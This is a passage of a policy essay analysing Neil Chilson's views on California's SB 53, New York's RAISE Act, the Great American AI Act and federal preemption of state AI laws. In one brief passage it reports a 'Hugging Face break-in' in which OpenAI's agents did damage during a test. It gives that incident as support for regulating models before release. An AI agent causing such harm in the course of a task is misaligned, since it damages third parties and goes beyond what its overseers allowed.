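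There are good arguments for the reader's view. The definition of a developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the rule about the original run. The legislature also told courts to interpret the act "liberally" in line with its purposes. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a law firm's compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have fine-tuned and estimate the cumulative computing used for each, which is sensible for a company that does not want to test the question in court.

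Chilson's reading is still better. On the reader's view, the words "the person has used" would have almost no effect, since even a tiny change to a frontier model would satisfy them. A student who fine-tuned one for an afternoon would become a frontier developer. On Chilson's view, both definitions have a purpose, because the clause about the original run stops developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting up their own training. If a developer trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and then uses 0.4 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 passes the threshold.

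SB 1047 was clearer about who was responsible for a modified model. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer stayed responsible unless someone else fine-tuned the model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The table applies each rule to the company with $600 million in revenue, assuming the two larger amounts of computing cost it more than $10 million.

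| Operations the company uses for fine-tuning | SB 53, Chilson's reading | SB 53, the reader's reading | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | No duties | Large frontier developer | Original developer responsible |
| 5 × 10^25 | No duties | Large frontier developer | Company responsible |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Company responsible |

The middle row shows a gap in SB 53. The company has added computing equal to a quarter of the original amount, which could change the model a great deal. But if Chilson's reading is right, the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report, and neither does the original developer, because it did not release the new version. His proposed sentence would have confirmed that the original developer was not responsible without making anyone else responsible. A threshold like SB 1047's would have done both.

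### His two predictions

Chilson expected large companies to customise other developers' models instead of training their own. He predicted that if this became common, "California will push legislation to regulate those large companies, also." He advised small developers to plan as though their exemption would narrow or end. He gave no date for either change, and it is not clear whether any bill in California's 2026 session proposed either.

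The other evidence is mixed. Legislators had widened the exemption in the summer of 2025 by raising the threshold, and New York later replaced its own test with California's. The recommendations Newsom ordered after the Hugging Face break-in are mostly about what developers must do, while Chilson's predictions are about which companies the law covers.

But the legislature did leave open the possibility of ending the exemption for smaller companies. It warned in SB 53's findings that their models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Chilson took this as a near-admission that the exemption was temporary. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must aim for the definition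 of a large frontier developer to cover "well-resourced" developers, so it is more likely to suggest a different measure of resources than to recommend dropping the exemption. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can turn them into law.

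## How do the two laws fit Chilson's case for federal preemption?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the kind of state law Chilson most wants Congress to replace, because both regulate the companies that train AI models. He was calling for federal preemption six months before Newsom signed SB 53. But he did not call for it in his post on SB 53, and he does not appear to have written about RAISE by name. The link between his case and the two laws comes from his 2026 articles about state rules for frontier developers in general.

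### What he asked for in 2025

In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures and proposed several ways to limit them. The president would declare that the country should have a single, light-touch set of AI rules. Federal agencies would say which state AI laws could make a state lose federal money, including broadband grants. The attorney general would prepare to support private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Congress would then override restrictive state laws.

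Chilson and Smith wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, not models. They wrote that models "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". SB 53 is based on the opposite view, since it requires large developers to manage risks from models they use only in-house. The Hugging Face break-in supports that view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before any customer was involved.

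Chilson also thought states needed few new laws about uses of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* quotes him to support the argument that bad uses are already illegal. If that is right and states should not regulate models, they have little left to regulate.

In April he made preemption the first of six recommendations in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He granted that some state bills were "helpful and targeted on state-related concerns". He worried most about competition, arguing that if every state has its own rules, only the largest companies can afford to comply with them all. This argument fits SB 53 badly because the law imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

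His best-known line on the subject appeared in Reason magazine that October, in Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (2025). Responding to supporters of federalism, who often describe the states as laboratories that test policies for the rest of the country, Chilson said that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". His example was the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions, which he said forced companies to re-engineer products they sold nationwide. He was not talking about SB 53, and the comparison would fit it only loosely, because SB 53 affects people outside California mostly by letting them read safety documents that a company has to publish anyway.

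In *More on SB 53*, from September 2025, Chilson accepted that states would legislate. He asked California to fix the bill or, if it was too late, to put his changes "first on the agenda for any follow-on measure." He ended the post by hoping that other state legislatures would learn from the bill's faults. Although he wanted states out of the field, the moratorium had failed, and better state laws were the most he could get for the time being.

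### The executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, but the attempt failed, as the moratorium had. By November 17, House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress has to pass that bill every year, so it attracts measures that might fail alone. Bullock (2025) dates the attempt to insert the provision to November 20 and notes that nobody had published its text four days later.

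President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws closely resembles what Chilson and Smith had proposed that March. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to WLF (2026), a Washington Legal Foundation commentary. States with disfavored AI laws could lose some federal funds, including broadband money, and two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House may not have gotten these ideas from Chilson, since others in Washington were making similar proposals.

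An executive order can only pressure states through money and lawsuits; it cannot repeal a state law. By June, according to WLF, other agencies had missed deadlines the order set. SB 53 had taken effect on schedule, and Hochul had signed the final version of RAISE.

In a four-page legislative framework published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (quoted in Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*). Chilson defended the framework on April 8 in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (2026). He pointed out that it would let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws, control zoning for data centers and decide how their own agencies use AI. Building models was different, he argued, because a company trains a model in one state and releases it nationwide. If frontier developers had different duties in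 California, Colorado and North Carolina, the strictest state's rules could become the national standard. He called this "regulatory overreach by a handful of state legislatures".

This is the clearest link he makes between frontier rules and preemption, although he names neither SB 53 nor RAISE. New York would have been a more natural example than Colorado, because Colorado's AI legislation is mainly about automated decisions that affect individuals and Hochul had signed the final RAISE Act only 12 days earlier. But New York's duties were by then nearly the same as California's, so they would not have illustrated states imposing "different obligations" well.

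### The Great American AI Act

On June 12, 2026, the federal government used export-control powers to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the intervention "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem", in a passage quoted in R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. Such unpredictable federal action is awkward for anyone who expects federal control to bring consistency. Chilson's answer was that Congress should write the rules.

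A draft bill to do so already existed. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the Great American AI Act for comment. It would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, in language taken partly from SB 53, and would add outside audits. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

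Chilson and Charlie Bullock of LawAI disagree about how broad that clause is. In July, Bullock (2026) praised the draft's safety rules in *Congress Should Do Something* but called its preemption "sweeping". Chilson replied in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that it was "extremely narrow", and that Bullock kept leaving out the word "model". A model is the set of trained weights, and a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Few companies train frontier models, while a vast number of companies and hobbyists build systems. The draft also expressly exempts state laws about what happens "upon or after" a model's release.

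Bullock worries that courts may give more weight to what a law does than to what it says. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from giving such orders. Similarly, a child-safety law for chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Chilson answers that chatbot companies can usually comply without changing the model, for example by using filters, parental controls and human review.

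Chilson has the better reading of the text, and his answer about chatbots is persuasive for the laws they discuss. He concedes that the clause would probably also reach some of California's privacy rules and part of its law on documenting training data. The clause is "narrow" in the sense that it would preempt few laws, but its effect on SB 53 and RAISE would be drastic. Bullock had written that a few commentators expected the clause to preempt only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Chilson acknowledged that he had "previously pointed to a few state-level frontier AI safety laws" as examples of what it would cover, which is the closest he comes to mentioning RAISE.

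Part of SB 53 may even survive under his reading. The law's frontier AI framework is largely about testing and decisions before release, which the draft counts as development. But a transparency report is due when a developer releases a model, and many reportable incidents would happen later. California could argue that these reporting duties concern activities "upon or after" release and are therefore not preempted.

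Bullock has a stronger objection, which does not depend on the missing word. State legislatures may want tougher frontier laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable, and the clause would block those too. He would accept Congress replacing the existing state frontier laws with federal rules on the same subjects, and he thinks many AI safety advocates would as well. If Chilson's reading is right, his side would give up little by clarifying the clause, and the amendment might win the bill considerable support.

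Chilson does not say whether he supports the rest of the draft. He had judged that SB 53's costs outweighed its benefits, and the draft would apply similar duties nationwide and add audits. His 2025 comment suggests how he could accept such a bargain. It proposed a "safe harbor" that would exempt developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed some light-touch practices. Disclosure rules could serve as those practices, but mandatory audits would be harder to call light-touch.

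### How his objections would apply to RAISE

The table shows how Chilson's published objections to the California bills would apply to New York's law. The answers are inferences from the texts, because he does not appear to have discussed RAISE.

| Chilson's objection | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rules on how companies develop models (his complaint about SB 1047) | Applies | Mostly does not apply |
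| Unclear reporting duties when someone else modifies a model | Does not apply in this form, because there was no transparency report | Applies |
| Whistleblower rules that could delay layoffs and create evidence for lawsuits | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A threshold based on company revenue | Does not apply | Applies |
| Costs greater than benefits | Probably applies | Probably applies |

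The June 2025 bill would probably have bothered him far more than SB 53. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains that the bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required safeguards against such risks. Both rules depend on the word "unreasonable", which made SB 1047 hard to interpret. The ban is also a better example of escaping fumes than anything in SB 53. A developer could have withheld a model from New York alone, but a finding there that the model was too dangerous to release would have been hard to ignore elsewhere.

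Hochul's amendment removed these rules but added two of the problems Chilson had found in California's bill: the revenue threshold and a transparency report without the sentence he wanted about modified models.

He would probably also dislike New York's new rule-writing office. In the 2025 comment, he and Smith wanted federal AI rules to pass a cost-benefit test and avoid "excessive bureaucracy".

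### Is there a patchwork?

The number of state AI bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills never become law and most don't address frontier development. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* summarizes a survey in which roughly three-quarters of state AI bills dealt with uses of AI, not with how companies design or develop models. Its argument is close to Chilson's, and its publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, has a profile of him. But the summary names no author, and the profile doesn't connect him to the survey.

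Chilson's position changed in a way that weakens the patchwork argument. In 2025 he warned about hundreds of bills, but in 2026 he defended the Great American AI Act on the grounds that the number of state laws regulating model development is "very small". If so, developers don't yet face much of a patchwork in model development, where he most wants preemption. He could reasonably reply that Congress should act before more states pass such laws, but that is an argument about the future.

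New York's amendment is the best evidence against Chilson's case. The state had passed a very different law, then gave up most of it to match California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer consider this convergence more important than the differences that remain. The trade group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Some supporters of the original bill had wanted to keep the differences. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged New Yorkers to ask Hochul not to reduce the bill to "parity with SB 53".

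The remaining differences do not conflict, so a company can obey both laws by following the stricter rule each time, with some extra paperwork. For example, a developer that reports an incident to both states within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Chilson wrote in April 2026 that a patchwork would make it "impossible" for a company to comply with fifty legal regimes at once. That would be true if one state required what another forbade, but the differences between these two laws are not of that kind.

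His other complaint, that the strictest state ends up setting the national standard, is much stronger. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had considered requiring audits but removed them from SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, will now need them because of the Illinois law, and an audit of how a company manages catastrophic risk cannot sensibly be limited to its activities in Illinois.

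Bullock, who likes the Illinois law, doubts that the state can make its audits work. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field is too new for that phrase to give much guidance, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. A federal agency could write them and license the auditors. This is a better argument for federal law than the cost of complying with three similar statutes, but it requires a stronger regulator than Chilson wants.

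New York's requirements could also diverge from California's without another vote by the legislature, because the state's new office can write rules. If other states copy Illinois, as New York copied California, developers will face one standard, but it will be stricter than the one California chose.

### Why the states went ahead

The usual defense of state laws is that Congress could have acted and has not. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly all AI-specific state law and "replaced it with nothing", as LawAI puts it. Chilson objects that a few legislatures are making rules without a "democratic mandate from the rest of the country". But senators from every state had the chance to stop them and voted almost unanimously against that version of preemption. That vote makes it hard to say that the states acted against the will of Congress, though it did not endorse SB 53, which had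 not yet passed.

State legislators from both parties have also defended their power to regulate AI. After the Great American AI Act appeared, more than 200 of them from 42 states signed a letter asking Congress not to preempt any state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

Others would accept a national standard but think SB 53 is too weak to be one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that if disclosure reveals an imminent catastrophe, federal experts will need legal powers to respond. SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. That weakness matters less while other states can pass stricter laws. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, the law's weaknesses would apply nationwide, and only Congress could fix them.

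By late 2026 Congress was moving away from preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described a federal bill called Frontier that would have adopted the framework of SB 53 and RAISE and permanently preempted the states. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, apparently a later version of the same bill, would leave stronger state laws in place. The news site Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the two other major proposals on frontier AI, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would do the same. Each would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026, but if one does, Chilson could get the federal rules he asked for without the preemption that was his reason for wanting them.
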